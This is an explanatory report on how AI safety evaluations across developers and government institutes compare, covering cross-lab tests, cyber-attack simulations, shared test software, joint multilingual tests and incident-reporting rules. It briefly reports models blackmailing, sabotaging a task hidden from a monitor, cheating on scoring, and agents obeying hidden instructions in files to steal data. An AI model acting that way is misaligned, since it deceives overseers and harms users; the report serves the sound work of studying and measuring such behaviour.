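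In a test of a dangerous ability, a poor harness can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's SHADE-Arena gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful one that it must hide from a monitor. The Claude models succeeded at the harmful task much more often than OpenAI's, which made them look much riskier. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to how well the models worked in its harness. To adjust for this, it divided each model's success rate on the harmful task by its success rate on the ordinary one. A model that succeeded at the harmful task 12% of the time and the ordinary one 60% of the time would score 0.2, as would a model with rates of 4% and 20%. After the adjustment, o3 was less effective at sabotage than expected, and o4-mini was more effective than expected. The adjustment works only if the harness lowers success on both kinds of task by the same proportion, which nobody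 has shown.

Anthropic had to change the blackmail scenarios before it could run them on o3 and o4-mini. In the changed scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic says these rates are not directly comparable with the other models' rates.

The two companies also tested Claude with different settings. Anthropic left extended reasoning off in its main test, while OpenAI usually turned it on. This choice affected OpenAI's results, and reasoning did not always help. Opus 4 deceived more often with reasoning than without it. In a test where a maths tutor must not give away the answer, Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Opus 4 with it. Combining the two reports would therefore mix results from what are, in effect, different versions of Claude.

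Testing every model the same way can also be unfair to one of them. OpenAI's models accept instructions through a separate developer message, which Claude doesn't have, so OpenAI left that message out of its main comparison on the tutor test. With the message included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, which OpenAI describes as a clear improvement for GPT-4.1. These results are closer to how a business would use OpenAI's models, although the comparison without the message is more equal.

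### Two auditors, two verdicts on o3

Anthropic ran a second automated auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which received no seed prompts and chose what to investigate. It investigated each model 50 times, mostly through short conversations, often of a single turn. Each investigation took the auditor about 100 turns and half an hour. Claude then picked out the harmful answers and scored how concerning they were.

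The first auditor found o3 more resistant to misuse than Claude Opus 4 and about as cautious as Sonnet 4. The second found no improvement in o3 over the two Claude models. The auditors used different underlying models, conversation lengths and topics, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Scoring may also have contributed, because the first result is an average over all conversations, while the second auditor searched for a model's worst answers. A model whose harmful answers are rare but severe could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

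The two companies' results for o4-mini also differ. OpenAI found it generally robust against jailbreaks, but Anthropic found it worse than Anthropic's own models at resisting misuse. The tests covered different situations, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. OpenAI varied the wording of forbidden requests, while Anthropic used long conversations that often began with instructions encouraging the model to cooperate.

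### Why Anthropic looked for broad impressions

Anthropic decided in advance not to prioritise precise comparisons. Its tools didn't work with o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, and it couldn't use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning. It also had more access to its own models and more experience with them. These limitations, as well as the models' behaviour, would have affected any gap between the companies' scores. OpenAI also wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons".

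Showing that a model can misbehave takes less evidence than showing which model is worse. A few clear transcripts are enough to show that GPT-4.1 will sometimes give detailed help with a violent plot, since a clumsy harness is unlikely to have produced such answers. Bowman and colleagues therefore recommend using the blackmail scenarios to show that a behaviour exists, not to rank models. A lack of misbehaviour is weaker evidence, because a model that never misbehaves in an unfamiliar harness may be safe or may have struggled with the tools.

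The exchange was also useful for finding gaps in each company's own testing, whether or not the scores were comparable. Anthropic thinks that designing a test of this kind involves too many choices for any single team to explore. OpenAI found Anthropic's tests for whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour valuable because they covered situations that its own testing had not prioritised.

### Talks about another exchange

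In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes this as a proposal whose details could still change. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, each company would access the other's models through an API, the interface that paying software developers use, and would agree not to keep the data from its tests.

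These terms could limit what the companies learn. If the ban on keeping data covered transcripts, a tester that later found a fault in its grader couldn't rescore the old answers. Unless the companies switched off their outside filters, as they did in 2025, each would be testing the other's safeguards along with its models.

A developer that tests a rival's models also depends on the rival for access. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025, the month the two reports came out, after OpenAI allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service. Bowman and colleagues expected exchanges like theirs to remain a small part of safety testing, because such exchanges take a lot of coordination. They thought publishing tests for others to run would reach more developers.

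### One simulated attack, many models

An outside evaluator has no model of its own to favour. The UK's AISI has run many developers' models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. Models get up to 100 million tokens per run. The network has no active defenders, so success shows only that a model can attack small, weakly protected systems once it has access to them.

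AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports the first complete solution. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. Results for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, followed in July. The Kimi K3 results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, its American counterpart.

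| Model | Complete solutions | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 | none | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The newer Mythos Preview solved the network in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, but ten runs each are too few to show that Mythos Preview is better at this attack. Splitting the nine successes at random between two groups of ten runs would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time, so two equally able models could easily produce this result.

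The likely size of the gap can be estimated from its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary if AISI repeated the whole experiment:

√(0.6 × 0.4/10 + 0.3 × 0.7/10) = 0.21

The observed gap is 30 points, and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 42 points, on either side of it. The interval therefore runs from a 12-point lead for GPT-5.5 to a 72-point lead for Mythos Preview. The formula is rough for such small samples, but a more exact one would still give an interval that includes zero.

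If the true rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This might not cost much. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 30 more runs at that price would cost $2,550. Newer models may cost more, and long runs also take staff time and computers.

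More runs would reduce the noise in this test, but they would not show whether Mythos Preview is also better at attacking other networks. In AISI's tests, the newer Mythos Preview also solved a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. On the six longest of AISI's separate, narrower cyber tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time within 2.5 million tokens, while GPT-5.5 did so on five and needed a higher token limit for the sixth. Each result is weak evidence, but all of them favour Mythos Preview, so AISI's results together support the ranking better than the count of 6 against 3 does alone.

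The two versions of Mythos Preview differ by three runs, the same gap as between the later version and GPT-5.5. A reader who saw only the April result for Mythos Preview would have concluded that it tied with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI likewise found the earlier version very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. Readers need to know which version of a model was tested to compare it with others, even when the test is the same.

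Counting steps uses more of each run's information than counting complete solutions. The best American models solved the network in 6 and 7 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 for Kimi K3. By the same calculation as before, a gap as large as 6 against 1 would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The best American models also averaged 28.5 steps to Kimi K3's 17, which shows that Kimi K3 usually stopped well short of the end.

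### How far behind are Chinese models?

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the programming and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

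Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results and said they showed that "American AI dominates". A government that wants its country's companies to lead has a reason to prefer tests on which they do well, just as a developer has a reason to publish its best scores. The figures can still be correct, but this incentive makes the choice of tests important.

In its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI said it had committed to its set of tests beforehand rather than choosing them by their results. CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report suggested a gap of about two months and placed V4 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI's scores for V4 and Opus 4.6 show why the two estimates differ.

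| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 44% | 60% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, partly private) | 46% | 63% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
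| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |

V4 leads on four benchmarks but trails by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which are in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model, V4 may have seen questions from public tests in training, or it may be weaker at these kinds of task. The scores alone don't show which of these explanations apply.

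CAISI combined the results using the Rasch model and rescaled them so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

These totals depend on how much each test counts. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together count as much as ARC-AGI-2 does alone. In a plain average of the nine percentages, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 4.8 points. Averaging within each subject first widens the gap to 7.7 points. Both weightings are reasonable, and a common tester has to choose one and apply it to every developer's models.

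AISI also tested V4 and found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 narrow cyber tasks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 five months earlier. On the simulated company network, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 and had not been among the leading models in cyber. AISI's estimate of five months covers one set of cyber tasks, while CAISI's estimate of eight months covers five subjects, so both can be right. The difference shows that "months behind" depends on the test, even when both testers are independent of the developers.

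### Unequal skill and access

AISI says its method probably slightly underestimates openly downloadable models such as V4, because it didn't look for the prompts and settings that would suit them best. So even outside evaluators, who test none of their own models, can know some models better than others, which was part of Anthropic's problem with o3.

CAISI took some precautions against this with V4. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommended, including keeping the model's reasoning between turns, and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. This was an easy way to catch mistakes, but GPQA-Diamond consists of questions and answers, so it doesn't test whether a model is working properly with tools. For tasks that required tools, CAISI gave all the models the same harness and token budgets, which may suit some models better than others.

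Models also differ in how often they cheat. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models from many developers. In 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. AISI has found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations. Even when every model takes the same test under the same rules, cheating that the tester misses will raise scores most for the models that cheat most.

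Small gaps in Gray Swan's ranking may not mean much. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 4.1%, and a model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. The ranking also depends on which behaviour is tested. Google DeepMind had the worst result on cheating, but two of its newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Neither test alone is enough to rank the companies by safety.

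Access is often the hardest thing to equalise. When AISI and CAISI compared Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with closed American models, they switched off the outer safeguards that the public versions of the American models have. Kimi K3 still had its safeguards, though they didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The way Kimi K3 was hosted also limited which tests the institutes could run. Its overall cyber score has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, while theirs draw on more tasks and more kinds of cyber skill.

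On that benchmark, the most capable models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. That difference is too large for the small number of tasks to explain, though a smaller one would have been much harder to interpret.

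## Shared government test software and joint tests by national institutes

No institute has the time and access to test every model itself. Teams could cover more models between them if they all ran the same tests in the same way. The UK's AISI has published software that makes this easier, and a network of government institutes ran three joint tests in 2024 and 2025 to work out common methods.

### How Inspect works

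In May 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, the software it uses for many of its own tests, for anyone to use and modify. AISI now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, according to the software's guide, *Inspect*.

An Inspect task combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. In a capture-the-flag test, the dataset holds the challenges and the correct flags. The solver is the procedure the model follows, which might let it run commands on a command line until it submits an answer. The scorer checks that answer against the flag or, for open questions, against a marking scheme. Testers can replace one part without changing the others.

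Inspect keeps the model separate from the task. It connects to each company's models through code that translates the company's format for messages and tool commands into Inspect's own, so testers can run the same task on a different model with a single command. The solver may still suit some models better than others, as Anthropic's harness did in 2025.

Inspect also keeps a log of each run, which testers can read in a viewer. In the 2025 joint test of agents, the institutes used such logs to study the models' reasoning, tool commands, token use and time taken. A reader with the log can check how a model got its score, which a system card rarely allows.

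Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests that AISI built with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. According to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*, many organisations had been writing their own versions of the same public tests, which duplicated work and left each version with little outside review. The collection started with dozens of tests in late 2024 and now has more than 200, including Cybench, SWE-bench and most of the benchmarks that developers commonly report. If everyone runs the same version in full, a shared copy helps prevent mismatches like the one that arose when Anthropic ran only 35 of Cybench's 40 problems. But the collection consists of open benchmarks, so it can't be used to compare results from the private tests on which developers base many of their danger ratings.

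### Who uses Inspect

UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* names two users of Inspect outside government. Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial and now builds all its new tests on it. METR has built its test-running platform on Inspect. AISI adds that other government institutions have adopted Inspect but doesn't name them. The joint tests show that two of them are the European Union's AI Office and Australia's institute.

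There is much less evidence that AI developers use Inspect for their own safety tests. Allaire wrote in 2024 that "frontier labs" were among the more than 50 contributors to its code, a number that has since passed 240. But a developer might contribute code so that outsiders can test its models properly, and still use other software internally. AISI's examples of Inspect users include no developer of advanced models. The scores in system cards may therefore come from different software than the scores institutes get with Inspect, even when the test has the same name.

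### One task, two scores

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two teams run the same Inspect task on the same model. The task has 40 equally hard challenges.

Team A uses a simple solver, a limit of 1 million tokens, one attempt per challenge and a grader that makes no errors. Team B uses a solver with better tools, a limit of 5 million tokens and a grader that also passes 10% of failed attempts. Team B makes five attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any of them passes. Team A reports a score of 20% and Team B reports 90%. The table starts with Team A's settings and changes them to Team B's one at a time.

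| Settings | Chance that one attempt passes | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| All of Team A's | 20% | 20% |
| Add B's solver | 25% | 25% |
| Add B's token limit | 30% | 30% |
| Add B's grader | 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 37% | 37% |
| Add B's five attempts | 37% | 1 − 0.63^5 = 90% |

Anyone with Team B's logs could undo most of the difference. Regrading the saved answers with Team A's grader and averaging the single attempts would lower the score to 30%. Counting only the successes that took 1 million tokens or fewer would then lower it to 25%. This last step assumes that the model would have worked the same way under the smaller limit.

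The remaining 5 points come from the solver. The teams can't use the logs to correct for this difference, because the model would have taken different steps with another solver, so someone would have to run the test again. Team A's score also has a standard error of about 6 points with only 40 attempts, so the teams couldn't be confident that the solver had made any difference.

The correction works only from the larger token budget to the smaller one. Team A stopped its runs at 1 million tokens, so its logs can't show what the model would have done with 5 million.

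| A shared task fixes | The log records | Testers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The challenges and correct answers | The solver, prompts and tools that the team chose | Whether success on the task predicts real harm |
| A default solver and scorer | Token use and the number of attempts | How hard to try to raise the score |
| The format of the log | The model's answers and the grader's verdicts | What counts as a harmful answer |
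| | | Which score should trigger stronger safeguards |

### The 2024 pilot

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Just before the network's first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly downloadable model. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their results.

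On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute first measured a score of 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, within 0.2 points of the American score, while the British score was still 1.6 points below it.

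The gap was larger on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. The institutes scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of what the model gives that is right) and recall (the share of the right answer that it gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The UK institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and got a score of 73.3. Singapore's institute gave it basic instructions and four examples, and got 77.5. The US institute told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time improving the prompt, and got 82.7. The 9.4-point gap between the UK and US scores came from these differences in method, not from a mistake by any institute. The US score is the best guide to what the model can do with careful prompting, while the UK score is closer to what a casual user would get. To close the gap, the institutes would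 have had to agree on what they wanted to measure.

The institutes used both Inspect and Moonshot, Singapore's open-source test software, but they didn't report how much the choice of software changed the scores. Prompts and other settings also differed, so the published scores can't show whether Inspect and Moonshot would produce similar scores with identical prompts and settings. The network thought GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, so the same variations in method could matter more on a harder test.

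The US also tested the model in 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were always in English, which may have helped the model more in some languages than in others.

### The early 2025 test across languages

The next joint test checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore used Moonshot to test two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Institutes from nine members of the network took part and translated more than 6,000 prompts. An AI model judged each answer, and people at the institutes then judged the answers in their own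 languages.

Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The models usually did slightly better in English, but their results in every other language were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result.

The disagreement between the AI judge and the human reviewers was sometimes larger than these differences between languages. They disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These disagreements were unlikely to cancel out in the average, because the most common kind went in one direction. A model gave a warning and then harmful information anyway, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning. A comparison of languages based on the AI judge alone could therefore have reflected the judge's weaknesses as much as the models' safeguards.

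The human reviewers didn't share a standard either. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers and applied Canadian law. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether the model would help with a copyright violation. In a country where the poem was still protected, a reviewer could reasonably reject an answer that the Canadians accepted, even if common software gave both reviewers the same prompt and answer.

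The UK led a separate set of cyber tests on Mistral Large, using Inspect. The institutes ran Cybench's 40 problems ten times each in English and Korean, for 800 runs. They also ran 13,000 prompts from a French test ten times each. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that the logs were quicker to review than in the pilot because the institutes had agreed on prompts and software beforehand. That is good evidence that shared software saves work. The summary doesn't include scores from different institutes, so it can't show whether their results also became more alike.

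### The mid-2025 test of agents

The largest joint test covered AI agents, and every member of the network except the US took part. The network published results in July 2025. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed as a paper in January 2026.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and ran them on Moonshot. A large closed model and a smaller open one attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. In a third group, the request was harmless but vague or easy to handle unsafely.

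The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% by language. The smaller one passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. These averages are hard to interpret because an agent passed a harmful task by refusing it, but passed a harmless one only by completing it safely or asking for clarification. Many failures on harmless tasks came from agents that couldn't use the tools, sometimes because of translation errors.

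A lack of ability could also make an agent look safer. On tasks about sensitive information, the smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's reviewers thought this was because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, not because it was better at recognising them as malicious. If they are right, the model could become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improves.

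Two AI judges scored the agents' work. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Sometimes the judges misread a harmful request as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task but stopped to ask a question. Human reviewers failed it for starting, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. The judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, but both were stricter in Mandarin. France's institute noticed that the judge's prompt included a question about whether each request was malicious, although the testers already knew, and tried a version without it.

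The UK led the cyber tests. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute ran two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and InterCode, an easier set of 79 problems. They started from common settings, with ten attempts per problem and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time.

| What changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| The set of problems | By far the largest effect: Model E averaged 67.5% on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench in one set of runs |
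| The prompt | No significant effect |
| The removal of a Python or command-line tool | No significant effect overall, because the models found ways round it, though they used many more tokens |
| A token limit of 5 million instead of 2.5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| A higher temperature | Lower scores for one of the two models |

The report contradicts itself on which model the temperature setting affected. Its detailed analysis shows Model E getting worse as its answers became more random, but its list of key findings names Model F. The institutes suggest that Model F was stable in the detailed analysis because its other settings restricted it to the 64 most likely tokens at each step, which limited how erratic a higher temperature could make its answers. The same temperature, entered in the same software, could therefore produce different amounts of randomness in the two models.

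The finding on token limits doesn't apply to stronger models either. Model E used up its budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but it was mostly repeating itself, so a larger budget didn't help. AISI later tested stronger models and found large gains between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. If the network had adopted a common limit of 2.5 million tokens after the 2025 test, every institute that followed it would have underestimated those models. Seah and colleagues advise testers to try several limits on a similar model and choose one beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping.

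The logs also revealed faults in the tests. One InterCode problem told the model to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This mistake directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The models might have failed some of those problems anyway, but the faults probably lowered their scores. If several teams use the same faulty copy of a problem, their scores can match and still be too low, so agreement between them wouldn't reveal the fault.

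### From joint tests to written guidance

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed the network's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and narrowed its focus to the science of testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint test after the one on agents.

In 2026, with the UK as coordinator, the network worked mainly on guidance. Members agreed that testers should state their aims before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain their results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists basic questions that remained open, including whether a test should rest on a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm, how much information testers should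 share, and how flexible a common report template should be.

The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers who compare models always use the same graders and marking schemes. It allows different prompts and settings for each model when testers want to measure the best each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Under this rule, the three different prompts in the pilot's reading test were acceptable if each institute explained its aim.

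The document also asks testers to keep full logs of the model's and the grader's work, and to record the exact model version, the company hosting it, the test code version and all settings. The host matters because two companies can run the same model differently, for example by compressing it to save computing power. Testers should therefore check that their early results roughly match published scores. They should also check an AI grader against human judgements on a sample of answers.

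Some of this advice could make results harder to compare. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80% of a test for tuning and keeping the other 20 to 30% for the final score, so that a model isn't tuned on the questions that produce its score. On a test with 40 questions, that leaves 8 to 12 for the final score. If the test has no standard split, each team makes its own, so two teams could report scores on different questions. Suppose each team keeps 10 questions, runs them once and tests a model that answers half of all such questions correctly. By chance, the two scores could differ by up to about 44 percentage points (95% range, 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/10)). An agreed split would remove the part of this difference that comes from the choice of questions.

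The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of agents, safeguards and propensities, and studies of how much a model helps people, although some of its advice applies to agents. Much of the evidence behind danger ratings comes from the excluded tests and studies. The network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

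### Who runs the tests and who makes the judgements

Shared software and joint tests can still leave most of the decisions to a few institutes. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each member did. In every joint test, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. In the test of agents, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, but Singapore ran those tasks and Kenya's reviewers worked within Singapore's scoring framework. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the last of which Kenya reviewed.

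National wealth alone doesn't explain this division of work, because Canada also has no documented model runs in any of the three tests. The reports don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run the models. Still, when one institute runs a test for nine participants, it produces only one independent measurement, even though nine institutes have reviewed it. The pilot shows more clearly how much institutes differ, because three of them ran the same model separately and published their own scores.

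Supporters of shared software can cite the mathematics scores in that pilot, where a 6.5-point difference between Singapore and the US nearly vanished once the institutes had compared their code and logs. Using common software from the start might have prevented the difference. Critics can cite the reading test, where deliberate choices about prompts caused a larger difference, and the Canadian copyright case, where the software worked properly but the right verdict depended on local law. Both examples support the objection that shared software standardises how a test runs but not how people interpret the results.

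The objection matters most for danger thresholds. If two institutes run the same cyber task with identical settings, they can agree that a model solved 60% of the challenges and still disagree about whether that makes it dangerous. Common settings and a common grader may be enough if the goal is only to rank two models on that task.

Shared logs could also help an institute compare developers' private tests, even if the developers never publish the questions. If two developers gave the institute full logs of their own cyber tests in the same format, it could regrade both sets of answers by one standard and apply the smaller of the two token limits to both. The institute would still need a shared model or shared test items to find out which developer's test was harder.

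## Incident databases and reporting rules

Test scores come from planned experiments. An incident enters a record only if someone notices and reports it and an editor or official then decides that it counts. Records can diverge at each of these steps.

Public databases mostly collect events that journalists have already covered, while reporting laws require developers to tell a government office directly, usually in confidence. The two routes bring in different events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. The victim of such a crime can go to the police or the press without the developer's help. But if an agent gets out of a test environment and does no damage, the developer's staff may be the only people who know.

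### What the public collections count

Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, which records publicly documented allegations. It defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The database omits events that nobody has documented publicly, and it can include allegations that later prove false because the editors don't rule on every factual claim.

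According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database held over 750 incidents, based on more than 3,000 outside reports. That is about four reports per incident, so a count of reports would mostly measure how much attention each event received. The editors have also developed their guidelines over several years as new technologies and kinds of harm appeared. A rise in some type of incident could therefore partly reflect changes in the guidelines.

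The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news articles and groups those about the same event. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

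The AI Incident Database counts a near miss as an incident, while the OECD classifies it as a hazard. For example, if both collections covered the same 60 harmful events and 40 near misses, the AI Incident Database would list 100 incidents and the OECD would list 60.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From January 2027, the office must produce a public yearly report that combines these incidents without naming the companies.

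| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | California's yearly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public documents, largely press reports | News articles | Confidential reports from developers and the public |
| Unit counted | An event, with all the reports about it | An event, with all the articles about it | A critical safety incident that the office has reviewed |
| Near misses | Counted as incidents | Counted as hazards | Excluded, apart from some cases of deception by a model |
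| Classification | Several schemes, covering harm, intent and the parties involved | Kind of harm, and whether it was actual or potential | Four legal categories |

The OECD has also written a template for incident reports, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. Countries can use its 29 criteria to describe incidents in the same way, while each decides how to respond to them. If two governments used the template, a reader could compare their reports item by item. But the template doesn't determine which events people report, so the governments' totals might still not be comparable.

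### Telling a near miss from harm

Even when an event is public, the available reports often don't show whether it caused harm. Of an early set of 100 classified incidents in the AI Incident Database, 41 are listed as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Near misses make up 27% of the 56 clear cases, but their share of the whole set could be anywhere from 15% to 59%, depending on how many of the unclear cases were near misses. Any comparison of near misses across companies would have to allow for a range that wide.

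The same set lists Google as the party responsible for the AI system in 19 incidents, Amazon in 7 and Tesla in 5. Google may have had more systems in use or received more press coverage, so these figures don't show that its systems were less safe.

Two people may also label the same incident differently. Researchers can measure this by giving both people the same incidents and correcting their rate of agreement for chance, as Goel and colleagues did when they compared models. Two people who assigned labels at random in the proportions above would agree on 0.41² + 0.15² + 0.44², or 38%, of the incidents. Agreement on 70% would therefore be only about halfway between random labelling and perfect agreement.

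More detailed schemes give the people classifying incidents more decisions to make. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's CSET, includes a version of its scheme adapted to the AI Incident Database. That version separates tangible from intangible harm and grades how imminent the harm was, which is hard to judge for a near miss. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe it would be. In its example, an explosion at a chemical plant poses a greater risk if many people live nearby. Two people could agree that an AI agent had reached a plant's control system and still disagree about whether an explosion was likely enough to call the event a near miss.

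### What developers must report

The EU has separate rules for AI products and for the general-purpose models behind many of them. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. This requirement was originally due to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

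Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had a different duty since August 2025. Under Article 55, they must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on Article 73. The guidance doesn't explain how to report, but the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the details. The chapter is part of a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow as one way to meet their obligations.

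The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's SB 53 but sets a shorter reporting deadline. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 53 is already in force, and California has opened an online portal for confidential reports.

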